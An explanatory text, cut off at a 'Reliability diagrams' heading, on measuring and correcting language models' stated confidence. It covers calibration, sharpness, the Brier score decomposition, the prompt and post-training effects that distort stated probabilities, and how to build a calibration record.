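# Recalibrating the stated confidence of language models with post-hoc forecast correction

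## Stated confidence, calibration and sharpness

A large language model's wrong answers read much like its right ones. Someone who has to rely on an answer can ask the model for the probability that it is correct. The number the model gives is its *stated confidence*, which many researchers call verbalized confidence. It can apply to a factual answer ("Canberra, 95%") or a prediction ("a 70% chance that the bill passes by June"). Some users ask for a phrase such as "almost certain" instead of a number.

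Language models' stated confidence tends to be wrong in a regular way. A model may consistently state 95% confidence in answers of which only 80% are correct. Post-hoc correction, or recalibration, uses this regularity to adjust the stated numbers without changing the model. Practitioners collect past answers or forecasts, check which were right, fit a function that maps stated confidence to the observed frequency of being right, and apply it to each new number. Meteorologists worked on the same problem for rain forecasts long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

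### Where a confidence number comes from

Stated confidence is only one of the numbers that people read as a model's confidence. Another is *token confidence*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Token confidence is calculated directly from these probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score lower just because it is long.

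A token probability applies to a specific string of text, but the same claim can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this example to point out that it is unclear how to turn token probabilities into confidence in an answer's meaning. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held each answer fixed and measured its token confidence once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. The average rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Token confidence was below the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and above it in all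 20 after the full prompt.

Agreement between repeated answers, or *self-consistency*, can be measured without token probabilities. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often the same answer comes back. This measures how stable the answer is, but a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 100 trivia questions for two model families. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. Every sample agreed on four of the nine wrong answers from one model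 and two of the eight from the other. Seventeen errors are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they are enough to show that unanimous mistakes are not extremely rare.

On harder questions, it is less clear whether agreement or stated confidence is the better signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the two on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to discard first. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few questions.

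Some methods also combine the signals. In P(True), the model judges its own proposed answer and the user reads off the probability of the token "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another hybrid, which stops the model after the "0." that begins its stated confidence and computes an average confidence from the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow.

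Methods of this kind require the model's internal probabilities, but a chat window or text-only interface returns only text. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) lists three alternatives: stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the token probabilities of a second, open model. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every question, and the open model's probabilities are not those of the closed model. For many users, stated confidence is therefore the only practical signal.

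A model's stated confidence carries information of its own. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the number back through a model's internal activity and found that a representation of confidence forms around the answer, before the model writes any figure. That representation explains a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. In some models, however, the signal nearly vanishes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Because almost every answer gets the same number, a correction based on that number can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

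### Calibration and the correction map

A set of forecasts is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies: of the claims given 80%, about 80% turn out true. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, write the condition as

$$P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where, for a language model, X is the question, f(X) is the stated probability and Y = + means that the claim is true. The condition applies to a collection. If the day stays dry after an 80% forecast of rain, that one forecast was not thereby wrong, and only a long run of 80% days can show whether the number means what it should.

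The running example is an invented record of 1,000 answers. The model stated 60% confidence for 200 answers, of which 50% were correct; 80% for 300, of which 60% were correct; and 95% for 500, of which 80% were correct. Altogether 680 answers were correct, so the *base rate* is 0.68. The average stated confidence is 0.835, and the model is overconfident at every level.

The *correction map* is the function that turns a stated probability into a corrected one. Silva Filho and colleagues call it a calibration map, and others call it a recalibration function. In this example, it can be a lookup table that sends 60% to 50%, 80% to 60% and 95% to 80%. The *calibration set* contains the past answers used to calculate those corrected frequencies, and it must not overlap with the data used to test the map. Real models produce more than three distinct probabilities, so practitioners usually fit a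 curve instead. Platt scaling, for instance, stretches and shifts the forecasts on the log-odds scale.

The *log-odds* of a probability p are $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% have 0.41, 1.39, 2.94 and 4.60; below 50% the values are negative. Log-odds can be shifted or stretched and still convert back to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas adding ten points to 95% gives 105%. They also show how large differences near certainty are, since going from 95% to 99% raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. In the example, the largest error in percentage points is at the 80% level, which is 20 points too high. The largest error in log-odds is at the 95% level, where the stated confidence has log-odds of 2.94 and the observed frequency has 1.39.

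Some of the error in a stated number comes from the evidence, because the model lacked a fact or the facts it had were misleading. *Method-induced bias* is the systematic error that comes from how someone obtained the number, such as the wording of the request, the answer format, the averaging of several forecasts, or the model's training. Kim and Kang's comparison isolates such an effect for token confidence, because the scores went from too low to too high while the answers and their correctness stayed the same. Stated confidence also shifted, by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, when Meyer and colleagues asked for it again with equivalent prompts and the same fixed answers. These shifts were enough to change 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8. Only the part of a shift that goes consistently in one direction is bias, which a fixed map can remove, and the rest is noise, which it can't.

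Calibration helps when somebody has to act on the number. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer loses 3 units and rejecting a correct one loses 1. Silva Filho and colleagues' rule is then to accept an answer if its probability exceeds 3/(3+1), or 0.75. A user who applies the rule to the stated numbers accepts the 80% and 95% groups, which means accepting 220 wrong answers and rejecting 100 correct ones, for a loss of 760 units. With the corrected numbers, only the group originally stated at 95% exceeds the threshold, so the user accepts 100 wrong answers and rejects 280 correct ones, for a loss of 580.

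### Sharpness, resolution and discrimination

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If the model in the example stated 68% confidence for all 1,000 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 68% of them are correct, but its forecasts would be useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are generally not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) adds that calibration is harder to achieve for more informative predictions.

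The constant forecast lacks *sharpness*, the spread of the forecasts around the base rate. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so computing it does not require knowing which answers were right. Measured as the average squared distance from 0.68, sharpness is about 0.042 for the example and zero for the constant forecast. A model could get a higher sharpness than either just by stating 99% confidence in every answer, but it would be no more helpful than the constant forecast.

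*Resolution*, which depends on the outcomes, is the average squared distance between the observed frequency at each forecast level and the base rate. In the example, it compares 50%, 60% and 80% with 68%. The model's stated figures only sort the answers into groups, so resolution would be the same if the model had written 10%, 20% and 30% beside the same groups. This is why, as Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can in principle always repair the reliability of forecasts but cannot improve their resolution.

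*Discrimination* is the ability to rank true claims above false ones, and AUROC is its usual measure. The example has an AUROC of 0.65, with ties counted as half. Discrimination and resolution both measure how well forecasts separate cases, but resolution compares outcomes across different forecasts, while discrimination compares forecasts across different outcomes. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, therefore lists sharpness, resolution and discrimination as separate attributes.

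Many papers use "sharpness" to mean something other than the spread of the forecasts. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) defines it as the variance of the observed frequency given the forecast, which is resolution. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) follows a usage from 1963, in which "sharpness" is the variation in outcomes that remains within each forecast level, so lower is better, and the spread of the forecasts is called "refinement". The sharpness of the same 1,000 answers is therefore 0.042 if it means the spread of the forecasts, 0.0156 under the 2023 definition and 0.2020 under the 1963 one. Part of the confusion arises because sharpness and resolution are equal when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since the stated numbers then match the observed frequencies. Here, *sharpness* always refers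 to the forecasts alone and *resolution* to the observed frequencies.

### The Brier score and its parts

The most common overall grade for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better. A correct answer stated at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The average over the whole example is 0.2273. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) summed the squared errors over both categories, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one.

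A single grade does not show whether a forecaster lost points through miscalibration or through lack of information. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973. If the forecasts take K distinct values $P_k$, with $n_k$ forecasts at each value and an observed frequency $f_k$ among them, and the base rate is $\bar{o}$, then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

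The *reliability term* measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is subtracted from the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it reflects the questions and the model's accuracy on them, and changing the confidence numbers does not affect it.

| Stated | Answers | Correct | Observed frequency | Added to reliability term | Added to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
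| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0065 |
| 80% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0.0120 | 0.0019 |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 0.0113 | 0.0072 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 68% | 0.0253 | 0.0156 |

Uncertainty is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, and 0.0253 − 0.0156 + 0.2176 gives back the Brier score of 0.2273.

The constant forecast of 68% has a reliability term of zero and a resolution of zero, so its Brier score is 0.2176, which is better than the model's. The model's stated confidences do contain information about which answers are right, but miscalibration worsens the score by more than this information improves it. By this score, a user would do better to ignore the stated confidences and use the base rate for every answer.

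In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert calculates the terms from the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts for the same answers: the stated forecasts (0.2273), the same forecasts after each is replaced by the observed frequency at its level (0.2020), and the constant base rate (0.2176). Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. The reliability term, here 0.0253, is how much a perfect correction map would improve the score. A fitted map will usually improve the score less on new answers, because the observed frequencies in this example come from the same answers being scored.

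The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. If a claim has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is p(1−p) + (q−p)², which is smallest at q = p. At a true chance of 80%, stating 80% gives an average score of 0.16 and stating 95% gives 0.1825. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. At the same true chance, an honest 80% averages 0.32 and a false 100% only 0.20. *Parametric decadal climate forecast recalibration (DeFoReSt 1.0)* (Pasternack, Bhend and colleagues, 2018) notes that an improper rule would reward a forecaster for not being honest. Brier also worried about forecasters who play the system, and wrote that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling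 nobody but himself". Propriety matters just as much when fitting a correction map, because a map free to take any shape and tuned to minimize absolute error would move every confidence level with an observed frequency above 50% to 100%. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper and penalizes confident errors more heavily.

### Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration

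The aim of recalibration is older than machine learning. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table, reprinted by Silva Filho and colleagues, that grouped 123 rain forecasts by stated probability and compared them with the weather; it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% band. Brier made a similar table in 1950 and concluded that the forecaster should "modify or adjust his scale", which amounts to recalibration. He also observed that forecasts near the extremes are generally the most useful. In 2007 Gneiting and colleagues combined the two goals in the rule that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, proved a weak form of the underlying principle, that a calibrated forecaster's distributions are on average at least as spread out as the true ones. Pohle (2020),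 in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, argued that the rule is hard to use in practice because it applies only to forecasts that are already perfectly calibrated, and proposed pursuing high resolution and low miscalibration together. Classifier researchers had meanwhile come to the subject through algorithms whose raw output was not a probability, such as the support vector machine, whose scores are distances from a boundary. John Platt's logistic curve, published in 2000, converted those distances into probabilities. Sun and colleagues state the modern aim for classifiers as finding a map that calibrates the forecasts while losing as little resolution as possible. Research on language models adopted both the aim and the maps. The early papers on stated confidence that Kim and Kang cite date from 2022, and in this work the number to correct is text that the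 model writes on request.

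## What distorts the number a model states

### Testing for method-induced bias

A model can state a wrong number because of how it was asked or because it lacks knowledge. Researchers can distinguish these causes by asking for the number in two ways while keeping the question, the evidence and, for factual questions, the answer the same. A fact that the model lacks is missing both times, so it can't explain a difference between the two numbers. The comparison has to cover many questions because a single number can change by chance. The average of the paired differences estimates the bias of one way of asking relative to the other.

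A model's stated confidence can shift slightly even when nothing of substance changes. When Kim and Kang put each model's own answers back into the prompt and had the model rate them again, the average stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination of model and dataset. Larger shifts in the same set-up therefore need another explanation.

The test can show that two requests produce different numbers, but not which number is closer to the truth. To determine which is closer, a practitioner needs outcomes, or a rule of probability that the numbers break, such as the rule that the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100%. The test also misses any error that all the requests share. If a model overstates its confidence by ten points on every request, the numbers will match, and only a comparison with outcomes will reveal the error.

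### Wording, context and scale

The wording of a correct answer can affect stated confidence more than its correctness does. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. Kim and Kang gave models two correct forms of the same answer, the dataset's main form and the first alias on its list, and had them write only the probability. The main form received 0.114 more confidence on average. Where the two forms were the same string, the difference was −0.002, and where they differed it was 0.152. The main form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, against 18% for the alias, so familiar phrasing may explain the gap. Across all four datasets, a correct answer in its main form received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs the two received the same number. On TriviaQA, the wrong answers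 received slightly more confidence than correct answers given as the alias.

Context can also change whether stated confidence or token confidence is the better signal. In Kim and Kang's test of token confidence on fixed answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token confidence had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only reversals too large to be statistical noise. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the context must have reordered the answers as well as raised their scores. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short answer and nothing else, which was enough to reverse the average comparison. Moving the label "Answer:" made little difference.

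A correction map fitted in one of these contexts failed in the other. Token confidence had Brier scores between 0.17 and 0.20 with a map fitted in the same context. With a map from the other context, the scores were worse in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.049 to 0.149 depending on the type of map and the direction of the transfer. This experiment covered only token confidence, but stated confidence also depends on its prompt, so it is safest to fit a map under the exact prompt that will be used.

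A model's stated confidence changes more when the confidence question is reworded than when the request for the answer is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the confidence question, which varied the scale (0–1, 0–10 or 0–100%), the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the phrasing. Across these versions, stated confidence scored 0.913 on the paper's measure of robustness to rewording, where higher is more stable. It scored 0.986 when only the request for the answer changed.

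The scale affects how informative the stated number is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on several scales, using questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. They measured how well the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the information available, with 1 meaning no loss. Every model scored higher on a 0–20 scale than on the usual 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A 60–100 scale lowered GPT-5.2 to 0.69, because the models gave numbers near the top of the shorter range instead of using all of it. The models answered each question again for each scale, so their answers could differ between scales, but accuracy stayed about the same.

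### Whose answer the model rates

A model usually rates an answer that it has just given, and this can raise the confidence it states. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They showed each model the same answer once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and once in the user's message. The average stated percentage was 18.1 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B, and it was 11.2 in a separate run with GPT-5.2. When the models used a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high", the six-model average gap rose to 26.8 points.

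The models' ratings were also closer to the truth when the answers appeared as the user's rather than the assistant's. The models rated all four options of each question, and exactly one option is correct, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the assistant's, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method of asking. When they appeared as the user's, it was between about 135% and 243%. Moving an answer into the user's message, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend, therefore reduces overconfidence, but a large excess remains. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect.

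The two prompts differed slightly in wording as well as in speaker. One referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", so the gap measures the effect of both changes. Some favouritism also remains when the prompt doesn't identify the author. Kim and Kang found that, on questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Presumably whatever led the model to produce the answer also makes it rate the answer highly. Anyone using one model to check another's answers should therefore not reuse a map fitted to the checker's ratings of its own answers.

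### Which outcome the question names

A forecast of success and a forecast of failure should be two ways of giving the same information. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, business projects and health habits, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. If the stated percentages are $s^+$ and $s^-$, their score for a scenario is

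$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-).$$

A model that gives 60% for success and 50% for failure has a Skew of +10. The test needs no outcomes, because the two numbers should add up to 100 whatever the true chance is. All 16 models had an average Skew that differed from zero by more than chance would explain:

| Average Skew, in points | Models |
|---|---|
| Above +13 | GLM-4.7-flash (+16.6), Llama 3.3-70B (+13.1), GPT-5.4-mini (+13.1) |
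| +9 to +13 | Mistral Large (+12.2), Qwen3-235B (+11.2), DeepSeek-V3.2 (+10.3), GPT-5.4 (+10.0), Qwen3-Next-80B (+9.6), Mistral Small (+9.6) |
| +4 to +7 | GPT-OSS-120B (+6.3), Claude Haiku 4.5 (+6.1), Gemini Flash 3 (+5.1), GLM-4.5-Air (+5.0), Gemini Pro 3.1 (+4.2) |
| Below 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) |

Skew measures whether a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimism and a negative one pessimism, but the formula rearranges to $s^+ + s^- - 100$, which treats success and failure alike. A model that gave an even bet an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would be very optimistic and have a Skew of zero. If it said 50% for success and 60% for failure, its Skew would be +10, which counts as optimism even though it overestimated only the chance of failure. The paper's breakdown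 is consistent with this. GPT-5.4-mini's average for success was about 7 points above 50 and its average for failure about 6 points above, while both of Sonnet's averages were below 50.

The result is still a clear case of method-induced bias, since the two answers contradicted each other even though the scenario stayed the same. The bias disappeared in 15 control items that stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, and so left the models nothing to estimate. Every model repeated the figure correctly, and the average offset was zero.

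Another experiment in the paper added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario, for instance that a founder had ten years of experience or none. GPT-5.4's estimates differed by 20.5 points between the two versions. That difference doesn't count as bias by the test above, because experience is evidence and should change the estimate. Hints and irrelevant details can cause bias, because they can change an estimate without adding evidence.

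The model's identity accounted for 35.3% of the variation in Skew, the individual scenario for 24.2% and the subject area for 3.7%, with the rest unexplained. A fixed correction for each model could remove the Skew that its scenarios share, but not the differences between scenarios.

### Post-training and the pile-up near certainty

Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, and then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of their six models by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence. The ECE of the stated percentages was higher after post-training in every model, rising, for example, from 0.17 to 0.41 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 0.68 for Qwen3 30B. These values are high partly because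 the models rated all four options, three of which are wrong. The base models' stated percentages were also poorly calibrated, but their token probabilities were well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

Post-training can shift the numbers a model states in either direction, so a user can't predict the direction of the bias just from knowing that a model has had post-training. Cho and Koshiyama measured Skew in eleven pairs of base and chat models. After post-training, it fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Two of the Llama comparisons are less reliable because the base models gave a readable number only about 60% of the time, but the other two Llama pairs had the largest rises.

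The finished models use very few numbers. On the 0–100 scale, Dai and Wang's six models each used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values covered 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right on 85% of those answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found the same clustering in three smaller reasoning models, which answered each mathematics problem ten times. Fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones.

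Rewarding a model for calibration does not easily break up the pile. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that score well, so it can learn only from numbers it actually tries. *On the Pitfalls* treats the choice of a confidence value as a draw in which value $i$ has probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values, training pushes the value up or down in proportion to

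$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A value the model almost never writes has a tiny $\pi_i$, so it gets almost no push even if it would score much better. When a single value has a 99% share, the pushes on all values add up to at most 0.02. One model already trained with a calibration reward showed the effect. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

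### Internal signals and the written number

A model's internal activity can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They recorded *activations*, the values a network computes at each layer as it processes text, and fitted *linear probes*, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of those values. They gave Qwen2.5-7B problems without mentioning confidence and measured how often it solved each one in 50 attempts. The output of a single probe correlated at 0.80 with that success rate.

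A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Its weights were nearly perpendicular to the first probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar then added the direction for stated confidence to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model wrote its rating. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 64.7% without the intervention and ranged from 23.1% to 99.0% as the intervention's strength changed. The problems stayed the same, so this experiment applies the test for method-induced bias inside the network.

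The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they may seem. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default, and two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated outputs. In larger models, the written number clearly retains some of the signal, though not all of it. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 for Dai and Wang's six models.

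The prompt also changed how the model's internal signals for confidence and accuracy were related. When Miao and Ungar asked Qwen2.5-7B only for a rating, the direction in its activations that separated high from low confidence was weakly aligned with the direction for accuracy, with a similarity of up to +0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity dropped as low as −0.63. They call this a "reasoning contamination effect", but their joint prompt requested the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request itself is a more likely cause. Either way, the result suggests testing whether a separate request for confidence works better than a joint one.

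A probe needs access to the network. Miao and Ungar used a probe to set the strength of the intervention for each question, which cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. A correction map works only with the written number, so it can't recover information the number doesn't reflect.

### The shapes of bias

How much a correction map can repair depends on the shape of the distortion. Suppose a model would state the probability $p$ if the method of asking added no bias, and that it actually states

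$$s = h(p, z),$$

where $z$ stands for anything else that affects the number, such as the topic or the phrasing of the answer. If $z$ has no influence and a higher $p$ always gives a higher $s$, each stated number comes from exactly one $p$, and a map can reverse the distortion completely. If several values of $p$ lead to the same $s$, or if $z$ matters, no function of $s$ alone can do so.

| Shape | Effect on the stated number | What a function of the number can do |
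|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | The log-odds all move by the same amount: 50% becomes 70%, and 80% becomes 90% | Undo it by subtracting that amount |
| Stretch | The log-odds grow by a constant factor: with a factor of 2, 60% becomes 69% and 80% becomes 94% | Undo it with a slope below 1 |
| Compression towards 50% | The log-odds shrink by a constant factor: with a factor of 0.5, 80% becomes 67% and 95% becomes 81% | Undo it with a slope above 1, which is extremizing |
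| Pile-up on one value | Many different chances all become, say, 95% | Correct the average level, but not separate the cases |
| Dependence on topic | The same number goes with different frequencies in different subjects | Correct the average over the mix of subjects, but not each subject |

Real errors often combine shapes. In the invented record of 1,000 answers, stated confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% were too high by 0.41, 0.98 and 1.56 in log-odds. A pure shift would have made these errors equal. Applying a slope of 0.55 and an intercept of −0.22 to the stated log-odds turns 60% into 50% and 95% into 80%, matching the observed rates, and turns 80% into 63%, close to the observed 60%.

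When a model states the same confidence for many answers, a recalibration map can only replace that number with another shared one. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it gave 100% confidence, so changing those 100s to 79% would lower their average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.166. The remaining 0.166 comes from giving right and wrong answers the same number, and only asking for confidence differently or using another signal could reduce it.

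Stated confidence can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on individual topics. Suppose a model states 80% for 100 legal questions, of which 90 are correct, and for 100 medical questions, of which 50 are correct. A map fitted to all 200 questions changes 80% to 70%, which is right for the group as a whole but 20 points too low for law and 20 too high for medicine. Anything else that varies from case to case and isn't an input to the map has the same effect, including the phrasing effect that Kim and Kang found. Mixing several prompts in one calibration set also causes the problem, but the practitioner can avoid this by using one prompt throughout or fitting a separate map for each.

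The right direction of correction also depends on the task. Models are usually overconfident about their own answers and their own chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance. Such numbers need to be lowered, often with a slope below 1. When models forecast future events, they often hedge instead, sometimes visibly in their written reasoning, and their forecasts stay too close to 50%. In an extreme form of this, 2% to 30% of the answers to Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios were exactly 50, depending on the model. Cho and Koshiyama excluded these answers when calculating Skew. Hedged forecasts need a slope above 1, but no slope will move a forecast of exactly 50%, because its log-odds are zero.

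A correction with a slope of 0.5 lowers a stated 80% to 67%, while one with a slope of 1.5 raises it to 89%. If a practitioner fits one map to factual answers and event forecasts together, the errors can cancel, leaving a fitted slope near 1 and a map that barely corrects either kind of number.

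## Collecting past forecasts and measuring the miscalibration

### Building the record

The model must produce the forecasts in the calibration set the same way it will produce future ones, so the first step is to fix the exact model version, the full prompt, the answer format, the sampling settings and any tools, such as web search. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the record should include the complete version identifier.

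Outcomes collected under one answer format may be nearly useless for correcting confidence stated in another. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice to answer or pass when the penalty for a wrong answer was twice the reward for a right one. The rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. Models still passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

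The software around a model can also change its numbers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system that limits submitted probabilities to between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% when a run times out. It is safest to keep both the raw response and the processed number, and to fit the recalibration map to whichever one it will later receive.

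The forecasts should come from the same population of questions that the correction will be applied to. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven models the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.231 in English and 0.561 in the African languages, so a correction fitted to the English answers would have been far too small for the others. The forecasts should also match in difficulty. In one set of tasks from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident on the hardest tasks but underconfident on the easiest, where their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and they were right 92.0% of the time. A correction fitted mostly to hard questions would lower the confidence on easy ones when it should be raised.

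The record of past forecasts should include responses that contain no usable number. In Grimbly's main test, about 7% of the English responses and 9% of the African-language ones lacked a readable answer and confidence. For the African-language responses, the prompt that asked for stated confidence was 0.8 points more accurate than a prompt that used token probabilities when only readable responses counted, but 2 points less accurate when unreadable ones counted as wrong. Silently replacing a missing forecast with a default value is worse, because the default looks like a forecast. Murphy's software replaced failed runs with 50%, and in one configuration a model submitted forecasts for only 6.2% of the prediction-market questions. Murphy left those results out. A recalibration map fitted to them would mostly have corrected the software's default. The record should therefore put refusals and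 failures in their own category, and any calibration result should be reported with their rate.

The next step is to score the outcomes, which automatic graders sometimes get wrong. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five errors. All five were among the roughly 50 grades checked from the mathematics grader, which had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. Such errors are indistinguishable from overconfidence in the data, so at that rate a recalibration map would lower the confidence in mathematics answers by about ten points too much.

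When a model forecasts a past event, the outcome may already be in its training data or search results. Murphy used questions dated after the models' advertised training cutoffs and filtered the search results by date. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the results that passed the filter, and these affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the system searched the web. Leaked outcomes make old forecasts look better than live ones will be, so the fitted map corrects too little. The choice of questions can also bias the record. A question such as "Will the company be sold by December?" can resolve to yes in any month but to no only at the deadline, so a record of the questions resolved by June contains too many yeses. Selecting questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this bias.

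The practitioner sets aside test data before fitting anything. All versions of a question should go to the same side of the split, including rewordings, translations, repeated samples and forecasts with different deadlines. Murphy's 400 forecasts covered 355 distinct questions, and because some had several deadlines they produced 791 outcomes. Murphy corrected each forecast with a map fitted to all the other records, which could include the same question with another deadline. Murphy warns that this may make the results optimistic. For events, the earlier forecasts should go into the calibration set and the later ones into the test set, because the map will have to work on future questions and a single surprise, such as a market crash, can decide many questions from the same period.

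### Reliability diagrams

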